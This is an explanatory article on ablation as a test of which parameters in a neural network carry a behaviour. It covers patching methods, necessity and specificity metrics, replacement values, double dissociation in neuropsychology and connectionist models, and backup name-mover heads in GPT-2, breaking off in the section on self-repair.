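# Ablation as a test of located parameters in neural networks

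## What an ablation test is meant to show

In neural network research, ablation means switching off or replacing one part of a trained network to see how its output changes. The word comes from surgery, and the reasoning comes from the study of brain injury. If damage in one place leaves a patient unable to speak but able to understand speech, that place probably has something to do with speaking. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, use ablation mainly to test claims about where a behaviour is located. A method might identify certain weights or units, called the located parameters, as responsible for a learned behaviour such as addition. To test that claim, the researcher removes those parameters and checks whether addition fails while other abilities remain intact.

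The result of an ablation test depends on exactly what the researchers removed, what they replaced it with, which other tasks they tested for comparison, and how much removing an arbitrary part of the same size would have hurt performance. A reader of the finished paper can easily miss these details.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, or parameters, which are numbers arranged in matrices. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes anew for each text as it makes a prediction. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use because it runs on a laptop, has 124 million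 weights.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of how these weights fit together. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running sum of the original token vector and the output of every earlier layer is called the residual stream. The stream is a channel that all the layers share and does no computation itself, so a late layer can use what a very early one added. The model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

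A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The heads work in parallel and move information between tokens. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds a transformed copy of the information there to the current token's stream. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, 144 in all. The MLP block works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by one matrix to get a longer list of values, applies a nonlinear function to each value, multiplies the result by a second matrix, and adds the resulting vector to the stream. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and a block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

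Researchers call a transformer's attention heads and MLP blocks its components. Some studies examine smaller parts, either neurons or single weights. A circuit is a set of such parts, with their connections, that is supposed to carry out one task.

A head's output is added to the stream, so setting that output to zero on every input has the same effect as setting the weights that produce it to zero. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves more specifically that erasing one direction from a head's output matrix deletes exactly one term from the sum. In general, though, the deletion also changes what other parts of the network compute.

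An ablation can also easily remove the wrong thing. In GPT-2, a shared matrix mixes the outputs of a layer's heads before they reach the residual stream. Code that zeroes a head-sized slice after the mixing removes part of the output of all twelve heads instead of the whole output of one. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing implementation and compared it with the correct one across all 144 heads. The two sets of measured effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

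### How researchers find candidates

The direct method is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the output of one part, such as an MLP block, with its saved value from the Louvre run. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, that block contributes to the difference between the two answers. The researcher repeats this for each block in the model.

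Each part costs one run per prompt, which soon becomes too much. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (activation on the second prompt − activation on the first) × (rate at which the output score changes as that activation changes)

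The rate is the gradient, which one backward pass through the network computes for every part at once. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for every part.

Attribution patching estimates effects with a linear approximation, but networks are nonlinear. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which an important part can score near zero. An attention weight may be in a flat region of its curve, where a tiny change has no effect but a full swap would have a large one. Or a part may have direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel, so a small error in either can be larger than their sum. A list produced by attribution patching alone is therefore best treated as a list of candidates, and the usual practice is to run real patching on the highest-ranked parts. The errors also cluster in a few components. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching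 with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

### From a failed task to a claim about location

Suppose the method picks out twenty components for addition, and the researcher removes them all. The model can no longer add, but its translation and reading comprehension are unaffected. The researcher concludes that the twenty components are responsible for addition.

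The list or the result could have several other explanations. The components might be active whenever the model adds without contributing to the sum, as a speedometer needle moves whenever the car does. Removing them would then leave addition intact, so the failure rules this out. Removing any twenty components might have hurt addition, and only a comparison with other sets of twenty can rule out such general damage. Or the twenty may do something that many other tasks also need, such as recognising that a token is a number. Calling the set an "addition circuit" would then be misleading, even though the ablation worked as planned.

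Necessity, in the sense that matters here, means that removing the located set damages the target more than removing a matched random set does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, who apply it to circuits for six tasks, define it as

necessity = (accuracy after removing the random set − accuracy after removing the located set) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

with all three accuracies on the target task. They draw the random set from components outside the located one, with the same number of members and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. The mix matters because a whole MLP block is a much larger piece of the network than one head, and a control that consisted only of heads would make almost any set with MLP blocks in it look special. A necessity of zero means that the located set did no more harm than the random one.

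To test sufficiency, the researcher removes everything except the located set and checks whether the behaviour remains. This guards against a different error, finding only part of the mechanism. A set can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. If the output needs both A and B, removing either breaks it, but neither is enough alone. If either A or B is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so a search that removes one part at a time would miss both. Self-repair, in which later parts of a network change their output and offset an ablation, can similarly hide a part's importance.

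Specificity means that the damage falls on the target and not on other tasks, and it is the criterion that deals with shared dependencies. To measure it, Li and Subramani locate a circuit for each of several tasks and compute, for a task A,

specificity gap = (accuracy lost on A after removing A's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost on A after removing each other task's circuit)

A gap near zero means that A suffers as much from the loss of other tasks' circuits as from the loss of its own.

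This gap shows whether removing other parts harms the task as much. People often take it to show what else removing this part harms, but testing that requires removing one circuit and measuring many tasks. The two results can differ. For example, removing the addition circuit might leave translation unaffected, while removing the translation circuit ruins addition because the translation circuit contains something every task needs.

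Huang's experiment tested whether removing attention heads harms more than the target task. In that task, GPT-2 small reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effect on half of the prompts, then removed them one at a time on the other half. On average, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412, which cuts its typical probability by about a third. For random sets of five heads, the same average was typically 0.029, and none of 1,000 draws reached 0.412. But when Huang subtracted the average harm that the same single-head removals did to an arithmetic task, only 0.139 remained, and about 8% of random sets equalled or exceeded that. In a larger rerun, the figure fell to 0.056, and 27% of random sets matched it. The heads clearly matter for copying, but there is no good evidence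 that their effect is specific to it.

The same experiment shows how accuracy can mislead on neighbouring tasks, the tasks close to the target that are used to check what an ablation spared. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 sums right before any ablation, so its accuracy on arithmetic could not fall, and a careless report might have listed arithmetic among the abilities that survived. The problem is milder when accuracy is near 100%, where the model can become much less confident and still give the same answers. Huang therefore measured log-probability, which can change even when accuracy is near 0% or 100%.

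### What stands in for the missing part

A network needs some value in place of the ablated part's activity in order to run. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the part's average over some set of inputs. Counterfactual ablation uses the part's value on a different but matched input, such as the same sentence with other names. Many papers call this resample ablation, but Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, reserve "resample" for a value from a randomly drawn input of the same kind. They also propose optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that harms the network's performance least.

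Li and Janson search for the least harmful constant because a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes information that later parts of the network need, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Later parts may then process the input as if it were a different input, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training, and there is no reason to expect sensible output from that. No constant carries information about the current input, so if one does less harm than another, the difference must come from spoofing.

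Li and Janson ablated the components of GPT-2 small one at a time on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. For the median component, replacing its output with the constant that did the least damage caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from zero ablation on this task therefore came from using zero as the replacement value.

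The methods also differ in what they remove. Zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show how such differences can affect a result in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a program rather than trained, that reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. The program uses one connection only for each token's position, which is the same for every input. The connection therefore looks unnecessary when its value is replaced with the value from another input, because nothing changes, but it looks necessary when zeros remove the position information. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, and the researcher has to decide whether working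 out positions is part of the task.

The choice of ablation method matters more with a trained model, because there is no source code to check the result against. Miller and colleagues re-tested a published circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small, the same task that Li and Janson used. The original study had removed everything outside the circuit and found that the circuit alone recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Other reasonable choices about what to remove, at which tokens, and what to put in its place gave scores above 100% or below zero. Miller and colleagues argue that the original researchers might have proposed a different circuit if they had used one of those methods.

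Any replacement value can make an ablation misleading. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which uses mean ablation, lists three objections to it: the average may be a value that the network never produces, its effect on the score is hard to predict, and it removes variation that the model may depend on. Values taken from real inputs can also combine into a state that the network never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, using a two-number system whose natural states all lie in a disc of radius r. If the first number comes from a state at the disc's right edge and the second from a state at its top edge, the combined state lies 1.41 r from the centre, outside the disc. This departure is harmless if later layers ignore its direction, but it misleads when it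 activates a pathway that normal inputs never use, because the output may then confirm the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason.

Patching and ablation can also disagree for a simpler reason. Khemais shows that patching measures the difference between a part's contributions on two inputs, while ablation measures the size of its contribution on one. Suppose two parts each add −1 to a score that starts at 0.5, and the sign of the total determines the answer. The total is −1.5. On a contrasting input, each part adds +1. Patching that value into either part raises the total to 0.5 and flips the answer, so each part looks decisive. Deleting either part raises the total only to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged and makes that part look dispensable.

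The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five heads from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B cut scores on an arithmetic test by 60.2% with zero ablation and 55.4% with mean ablation, while general performance fell by 1.0% either way. Removing five random heads made no clear difference to arithmetic scores. Agreement between zero and mean ablation is easy to check and is good evidence that the loss is not an artefact of the replacement value. Counterfactual ablation is often impractical in such studies because it needs a matched partner for every input, which a mixed benchmark of word problems does not provide.

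### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have made the same kind of inference for much longer, though they cannot choose the lesion. A single dissociation is damage that impairs task 1 but leaves task 2 intact. In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" for cases where one lesion impairs task 1 but not task 2, and a different lesion does the reverse. In the textbook example, patients with damage in Broca's area have trouble producing speech but can understand it, while patients with damage in Wernicke's area have trouble understanding speech but produce it fluently, though what they say does not always make sense.

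The second lesion matters because a single dissociation may occur just because task 1 is harder, in which case almost any damage will impair it first. A television can lose its colour and keep its picture, but not the reverse, so losing only the colour does not show that the two are independent. If the tasks differed only in difficulty, no lesion could impair the easy task and spare the hard one.

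Clinicians also distinguish selective deficits from differential ones, which ablation studies often blur. *Selective Metaphor Impairments After Left, Not Right, Hemisphere Injury* calls a deficit selective when a patient understands literal sentences normally but fails on metaphors. A deficit is differential when the patient falls further below healthy people on metaphors than on literal sentences, and both abilities may be impaired. The implications of even a clean double dissociation are open to argument because, as *Systemic neuropsychology* notes, networks without separate modules can produce one.

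### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model performs four tasks, and for each task a method has located twenty components. The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, after each set of components is removed. The last row shows the result of removing a random set with the same number and kinds of components as the set for addition.

| Removed | Addition | Subtraction | Comparing numbers | Translation |
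|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Addition's set | 18 | 24 | 72 | 68 |
| Subtraction's set | 27 | 16 | 70 | 67 |
| Comparison's set | 63 | 60 | 27 | 66 |
| Translation's set | 84 | 75 | 86 | 14 |
| Random set | 81 | 73 | 83 | 65 |

Removing the set located for addition lowers accuracy on addition from 90% to 18%, while removing the random set lowers it to 81%. Necessity is therefore (81 − 18) ÷ 90 = 0.70. Of the 72 points lost when the located set is removed, general damage explains 9 and the located set explains the other 63. A real study would draw many random sets, since a single one may be unrepresentative by chance.

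The row for addition's set shows that removing it also harms subtraction, which fell from 80 to 24. That is a loss of 70% of its score, against 80% for addition. The ablation therefore looks like damage to something that both operations use, perhaps the handling of digits in columns. Comparing numbers lost 18 points, a milder case of the same effect. Translation lost only 2 points, fewer than it lost to the random set, so a researcher who tested only translation would report that the ablation had removed addition selectively.

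The addition column shows whether removing other tasks' sets harms addition as much as removing its own. Addition lost 72 points when its own set was removed, 63 when subtraction's was, 27 when comparison's was and 6 when translation's was. The last three losses average 32, so the specificity gap is 72 − 32 = 40 points. The gap would be 66 if translation were the only other task, and 9 if subtraction were. A researcher could also raise the gap without changing the model by adding more language tasks. Seven more tasks whose sets each lower addition by 6 points would reduce the average to 13.8 and raise the gap to 58.2. An average over neighbouring tasks therefore means little unless the individual losses appear next to it.

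Addition and translation form a double dissociation in this table, if we ignore small losses no larger than those from removing the random set. Addition and subtraction do not, because removing either set badly damages both tasks. The best name for the addition set is something like "components for written arithmetic", and a researcher could have learned this only by testing subtraction.

### Behaviour and capability

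The 18% in the table was measured with one prompt format. The ablated model may answer "47 + 38 =" with a sentence that the scoring program marks as wrong, where the intact model gave a number. Or it may fail on digits but succeed when the numbers are written as words. In both cases the ablation has stopped a behaviour, meaning what the model does by default on some class of inputs. A single default score does not measure capability, which is what the model can still do under other prompts or after brief retraining.

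To test for the capability, a researcher first varies the prompt by rewording it, adding a few solved sums as examples, or telling the model to work step by step. If any of these changes restores accuracy, the model still had the capability. If none does, the researcher next retrains the model briefly on a small number of sums. Because retraining can teach a skill as well as uncover it, this test needs a control, which is a similar model that never learned to add. If a hundred training steps return the ablated model to 85% accuracy but bring the control only to 30%, most of what addition requires must have survived the ablation, in the remaining weights or in a form that a small adjustment could reconnect. If both models reach 30%, the capability appears to have been lost, at least judging by this amount of retraining.

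The result a researcher needs depends on their purpose. A change in behaviour may be enough for someone who wants a chatbot to stop swearing, but someone removing dangerous knowledge from a model that strangers can download and retrain needs the capability to be gone.

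## Selective damage in a microprocessor and in small trained networks

Researchers can check the reasoning behind ablation by applying it to a system they already understand. If removing parts one at a time gives a wrong account of a machine whose design is known, the procedure needs extra safeguards in a trained network, where there is no known design to check the account against.

### A processor running three games

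Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran this check on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already photographed the silicon of real chips under a microscope and traced the wiring, which made it possible to simulate the chip accurately enough to run original video games. The simulated chip has 3,510 transistors, each an electrical switch. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, started each game, and counted the game as lost if the chip never drew the first picture.

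Of these lesions (neuroscientists' term for such damage), 1,565 had no effect on any game, 1,560 stopped all three, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (The four counts total 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.) A lesion that stops only Donkey Kong and another that stops only Space Invaders would together make a textbook double dissociation. Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip has parts for particular games.

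Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". A game is a program stored in memory, not in the processor. The processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers. Its transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. When a lesion stops only Donkey Kong, it is probably because only that game, of the three, uses the affected operation before its first picture. A fourth game that used the same operation would fail too, and Jonas and Kording do not expect their lists to apply to other games.

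The 186 transistors are necessary for the games they stop, since almost half of all transistors can be removed without any effect. The mistake about specificity comes from having only two other games for comparison. The list of harmless lesions has a similar weakness, because the test ended at the first picture and a transistor that matters only after play begins would look dispensable.

Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have isolated a single function, perhaps by making the processor repeat one arithmetic operation at every step. If disabling a transistor then broke addition but not the copying of a number, they would have had evidence that the transistor belonged to the adder. They kept to whole games because neuroscientists face the same limit, as almost anything an animal does involves many functions at once. Researchers who study language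 models can isolate a function more easily, by writing thousands of prompts that differ only in the operation required.

Jonas and Kording accept that a larger lesion, such as removing the entire graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they regard knowing where a function is as only the beginning of understanding it. In *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (1991), Chater and Ganis had already examined the same kind of inference by lesioning a simple electrical system.

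### A network that learned to read forty words

A neural network is shaped by training rather than designed by people, so it might divide its work differently from a microprocessor. In 1995 David Plaut published *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, a study of lesions in a small reading network. Plaut and Shallice had introduced the network in *Deep Dyslexia* (1993) to explain a reading disorder that follows brain damage. People with deep dyslexia make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. One patient, PW, read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words. The only known patient with the opposite pattern, CAV, read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Together the two patients form a double dissociation, which seems to imply that concrete and abstract words are stored separately.

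Plaut and Shallice built a network with no such stores. In it, 32 units for a word's spelling connect through 10 intermediate units to 98 units for its meaning, and further layers turn the meaning into sounds. Ten "clean-up" units receive the current pattern from the meaning units and send back corrections, which move a rough pattern towards the nearest meaning the network has learned.

The network learned 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "rope" and "role". Each meaning unit stood for one feature, such as being hard or having a duration. Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words 4.7, because people find it easier to list facts about a rope than about a role. After training, the network read all 40 words correctly.

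Plaut and Shallice then deleted randomly chosen connections in one part of the network, and repeated this 50 times for each part and each level of damage. The table gives the average percentage of words that the network still read correctly.

| Connections removed | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 20% of those from spelling to intermediate units | 52.7 | 25.4 |
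| 10% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 91.2 | 87.0 |
| 70% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 28.4 | 42.7 |

Damage near the spelling units hurt abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up loop hurt concrete words more. Plaut and Shallice attribute both effects to the number of features in a word's meaning. A concrete word activates many meaning units, which drive the clean-up units strongly, so the loop can correct a meaning distorted by damage to the spelling pathway. An abstract word activates few meaning units, so the loop corrects it little. It depends on the direct route from spelling to meaning and therefore often survives the loss of most of the loop.

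Plaut and Shallice looked for signs of this division of labour in the undamaged network, with mixed results. The clean-up units settled near 0 or 1 for concrete words but stayed closer to 0.5 for abstract ones, as the explanation predicts. However, concrete words were also better organised by meaning before the loop acted on them. Plaut and Shallice had considered that the opposite might be true if abstract words rely on the direct route.

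The researchers created the difference between the two kinds of word when they chose how many features to give each. In an earlier report on the same network, *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (1991), Plaut and Shallice ask whether the results merely reflect what they built in, and answer "yes, but not simply". They had independent reasons for the difference in features, and they had not expected the advantage for abstract words after severe damage to the loop.

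Neither lesion was strictly selective, since each impaired both kinds of word, one more than the other. After losing a fifth of its spelling connections, the network lost almost half of its concrete words and three quarters of its abstract ones. No part of the network contains the abstract words, so labelling the spelling connections "the abstract-word module" would misdescribe what they do.

### One resource and two damage curves

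Two patients can show opposite deficits for a simpler reason. Suppose two tasks use the same resource, such as one pool of units, but respond differently as it shrinks. Performance on task 1 changes little until about half of the pool is gone and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily.

| Share of the pool destroyed | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
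| 20% | 95 | 80 |
| 40% | 85 | 65 |
| 60% | 45 | 55 |
| 80% | 10 | 40 |

Patient A has lost 40% of the pool and scores 85 on task 1 and 65 on task 2. Patient B has lost 80% and scores 10 on task 1 and 40 on task 2. The patients have the same kind of damage in different amounts, but each seems to have lost a different ability. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, notes that it is easy to produce in neural networks.

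We can see the artefact by comparing the patients on one task at a time. Patient A beats patient B on both tasks, as must happen if there is only one pool and more damage always lowers scores. A single pool of this kind cannot produce a crossover, where A beats B on task 1 and B beats A on task 2. The invented figures for addition and translation in the previous section show such a crossover.

The reading network passes this test when the two lesion sites are compared. It read concrete words better after the spelling lesion than after the severe clean-up lesion (52.7% against 28.4%), and abstract words worse (25.4% against 42.7%). The comparison between mild and severe damage to the clean-up loop fails the test because scores for both kinds of word were far lower after the severe lesion. The mild lesion left a slight advantage for concrete words and the severe one a clear advantage for abstract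 words, so a researcher with only those two results could wrongly conclude that the lesions caused different kinds of damage.

Graded damage guards against this mistake. The researcher makes lesions of increasing size at each site and plots both scores at each step. Plaut and Shallice used nine levels, from 5% to 70% of the connections. When they damaged the connections from spelling to intermediate units, the network did better on concrete words than on abstract words at every level, by between 6 and 27 percentage points. When they damaged the connections from meaning to clean-up units, the advantage for concrete words was never more than about 4 points, and from the 30% level upwards the network did better on abstract words. The amount of damage therefore does not explain the difference between the two sites.

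### Why larger networks behave more regularly

Plaut's title suggests that a double dissociation doesn't require modules, meaning separate parts with their own jobs. John Bullinaria and Nick Chater came close to the opposite conclusion, also in 1995, and Bullinaria later restated and extended their case. The two trained simpler networks, with one hidden layer between input and output, on both regular items, which follow a common rule, and irregular ones. When they damaged a large enough network, the regular items always survived better. This was a single dissociation, and they never found its reverse.

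Training changes the network's weights a little after every item. For a network learning to read English, practice on "dint" also improves "tint", because the endings sound alike, while practice on "pint" makes "tint" worse. Regular words support one another in this way but irregular words do not, so by the end of training the network's outputs for regular words are further from the threshold at which an answer becomes wrong. Random damage moves all outputs towards that threshold, and the irregular words fail first because they start closest to it.

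A small network can break this rule because a single unit may have too much influence on the output. Each output unit adds up contributions from the hidden units. Suppose that three hidden units contribute +9, −6 and −1, for a total of +2. Removing the first changes the total to −7 and reverses the output. The network then fails on the words that depend on that unit, whether or not they are regular. If a hundred units contributed about 0.02 each to the same total, removing any one of them would make almost no difference.

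Bullinaria measures this with a ratio:

contribution ratio = one hidden unit's contribution ÷ the total of all contributions

In a network with 30 hidden units, many contributions were much larger than the totals they added up to, but very few were in a network with 100 hidden units trained on the same task. As Bullinaria and Chater enlarged their networks, the apparent double dissociations became single ones. Bullinaria warns that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid these accidental double dissociations.

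On this view, Plaut's result is not a counterexample, because the two kinds of word rely to different degrees on the spelling connections and the clean-up loop. Damage to each site therefore produces a single dissociation, and the two dissociations are opposite. Bullinaria accepts the result and says the only disagreement is over the word "module". Jerry Fodor's modules are innate, hard-wired and closed to outside information, while Max Coltheart's definition requires none of these properties. Bullinaria suggests that researchers avoid the word and describe what their models do.

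This reconciliation is convincing, and it supports a more modest reading of a double dissociation in a large network. If scattered random damage produces deficits in only one direction but two targeted lesions produce deficits in opposite directions, the targeted sites probably contribute differently to the two tasks, though each may still contribute to both.

Bullinaria also found an exception to the rule when irregular items appeared more often in training, because frequent items survive damage better than rare ones. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones, the effects of frequency and regularity nearly balanced. Light damage then destroyed mostly regular items, and heavy damage mostly irregular ones. The rates of loss also depended on whether Bullinaria removed hidden units or connections. By choosing the right amount of each kind of damage, Bullinaria could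 produce a full crossover in a network with no specialised parts. The balance is delicate, but it may occur naturally, since languages tend to keep irregular forms only for common words.

A crossover within each task does not reveal this case, because the two lesions differ in kind as well as in amount. Using the same kind of damage for both lesions avoids the problem. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) surveyed the ways modellers damage networks, such as removing units or connections, shrinking weights and adding noise, and found that modellers had often assumed these methods were equivalent.

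### The tails of random damage

Two lesions of the same place, kind and amount can have different effects, depending on which connections they remove. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, measured how much difference this makes. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to form English plurals and past tenses. It learned 2,280 nouns (26 irregular) and 946 verbs (122 irregular). They then damaged the same trained network 1,065 times, each time removing a different random 3% of its connections.

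Performance on each class of word followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution across lesions, with most lesions doing moderate harm and a few doing very little or a great deal. Scores for different classes were only partly correlated, so some lesions spared regular verbs and severely impaired irregular nouns, while others did the reverse. A researcher who saw only one lesion of each type would find a double dissociation, even though the network has a single route and a single mechanism. Juola and Plunkett suspect that the published literature on patients contains such pairs, since head injuries with ordinary symptoms rarely lead to journal articles.

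Some features of the experiment make the extreme results look more impressive. The undamaged network got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right. Juola and Plunkett expressed later scores as a percentage of those 20, so each noun gained or lost moved the score by five points. They also chose an early stage of training, when they expected the network to be most sensitive to damage. When both classes were larger, as with regular and irregular verbs, almost no extreme cases occurred in one of the two directions. The experiment shows that chance can produce double dissociations, but a network with more training and a test with more items would probably produce fewer.

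Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, found a similar scatter in a reading network. They note that Plaut had already reported that random damage at either of his two sites could occasionally produce either deficit. They repeated the test in a simpler network, where 51 spelling units connect directly to 113 meaning units and the meaning units also connect to one another. They made 100 damaged copies by removing between 10% and 80% of the connections in one of the two sets. Damage to the spelling connections usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the opposite. Damage to the connections among meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more.

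Malharin and colleagues count the contrasting copies after spelling damage as a double dissociation, following the traditional view that one case of each type is enough. This criterion is easy to meet, because among 100 points near the line of equal harm, some will usually fall on either side. The difference between the two sets of connections is more informative, since it holds across nearly all of the copies.

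Repeating the damage is the obvious control, and it is much easier with networks than with patients. Juola and Plunkett point out that a modeller can damage the same network many times and use averages instead of individual cases. Repeated random lesions also give an ablation study its baseline. Among 1,065 random lesions, about ten will show a contrast that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of occurring, so the researcher has to choose the located parameters before seeing which lesion gives the most striking result.

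### What a double dissociation is evidence for

These results show that we cannot infer separate modules directly from a double dissociation. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes the view behind that inference, which is that the mind consists of discrete components, each with its own function, and that damage can sometimes disable one and leave the others working. A double dissociation cannot establish this view, because people must already assume much of it to interpret the result as evidence of separate modules.

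A double dissociation may reveal very little even when the two tasks do have separate parts. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater considers two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely, except that each has one small part of its own. Damaging each of those parts separately produces a perfect double dissociation, but a researcher who inferred two separate systems from it would be badly wrong about how the work is organised.

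Some philosophers of psychology reply that good research never needed the rule under criticism. They regard a double dissociation as ordinary evidence, which supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis predicts it better than its rivals do. Chater similarly recommends judging each piece of evidence on its merits. If, to use invented numbers, separate parts would produce a certain double dissociation in 80% of experiments and a shared system would produce it in 5%, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of separate parts by 16. But if the researcher searched through a thousand random lesions for the most contrasting pair, a shared system might produce a double dissociation as often as separate parts would, and finding one would hardly change the odds. Graded damage, repeated lesions and matched methods all matter because they make the result less likely if there are no separate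 parts.

Research on reading shows how such evidence can weigh against one account without establishing another. One patient, KT, read every regular word and every invented word in a test but only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Bullinaria reports that damaged networks with a single route from spelling to sound reproduce KT's pattern, including the type of errors, but not WB's. The two patients are therefore evidence against that kind of network as a complete account of reading. They do not establish the traditional alternative, in which a store of known words works alongside a set of pronunciation rules, because modules that work one after the other could produce the same two patterns.

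## A name-completion circuit that compensates for missing heads

The lesions in the previous section made networks look more specialised than they were. Ablation can also make them look less specialised, because a model may keep giving an answer after a researcher removes the parts that produce it. The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 small and the name task used by Li and Janson and by Miller and colleagues. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model performs this task, which they call indirect object identification.

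### The task and its heads

The model might read "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A simple rule gives the answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, and scored the model by

logit difference = logit of the right name − logit of the wrong name

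A score of zero means the two names are equally probable. GPT-2 small averages 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. It gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences.

The proposed circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and write a signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this signal to the last word, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name mover heads then attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads give the model a second way to detect the repetition. Two negative name mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

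Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching. They replaced one head's output with its value on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names, and held every other head at its original value so that the change could reach the model's output only directly. This measures the head's direct effect on the answer. They also found evidence in the weights, without ablation, that these heads copy names. When they passed a name's vector through a name mover's weights, that name came out among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

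### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that had unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

To find out why, the researchers repeated path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads now wrote the right name directly to the output. They took the eight strongest that did not already belong to another group and named them backup name movers, though they describe the cutoff as arbitrary. Only four of the eight resemble name movers in the intact model. Two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the repeated one. Both negative name movers also wrote less strongly against the right name, and one began to write in favour of it.

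Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same circuit again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using zero ablation and a single template. The table shows how much each group of heads contributed directly to predicting the right name.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
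| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The columns do not add up exactly because other parts of the model also contribute. The name movers write almost all of the preference for the right name, yet removing them reduces that preference by only about a tenth. The eight backups restore about 1.1 points. The other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, restore about the same amount, so the backups account for only about half of the compensation.

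Ranking the groups of heads by how much damage their removal causes would place the name movers far too low. In the same experiments, removing the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference by 1.31, more than four times as much as removing the name movers. This is probably because the backup heads also need the S-inhibition heads' signal about which name to avoid, and few other heads can supply it.

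### Why the measured loss understates the contribution

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the missing quantity as

self-repair = change in the right word's logit − change in the removed head's direct effect

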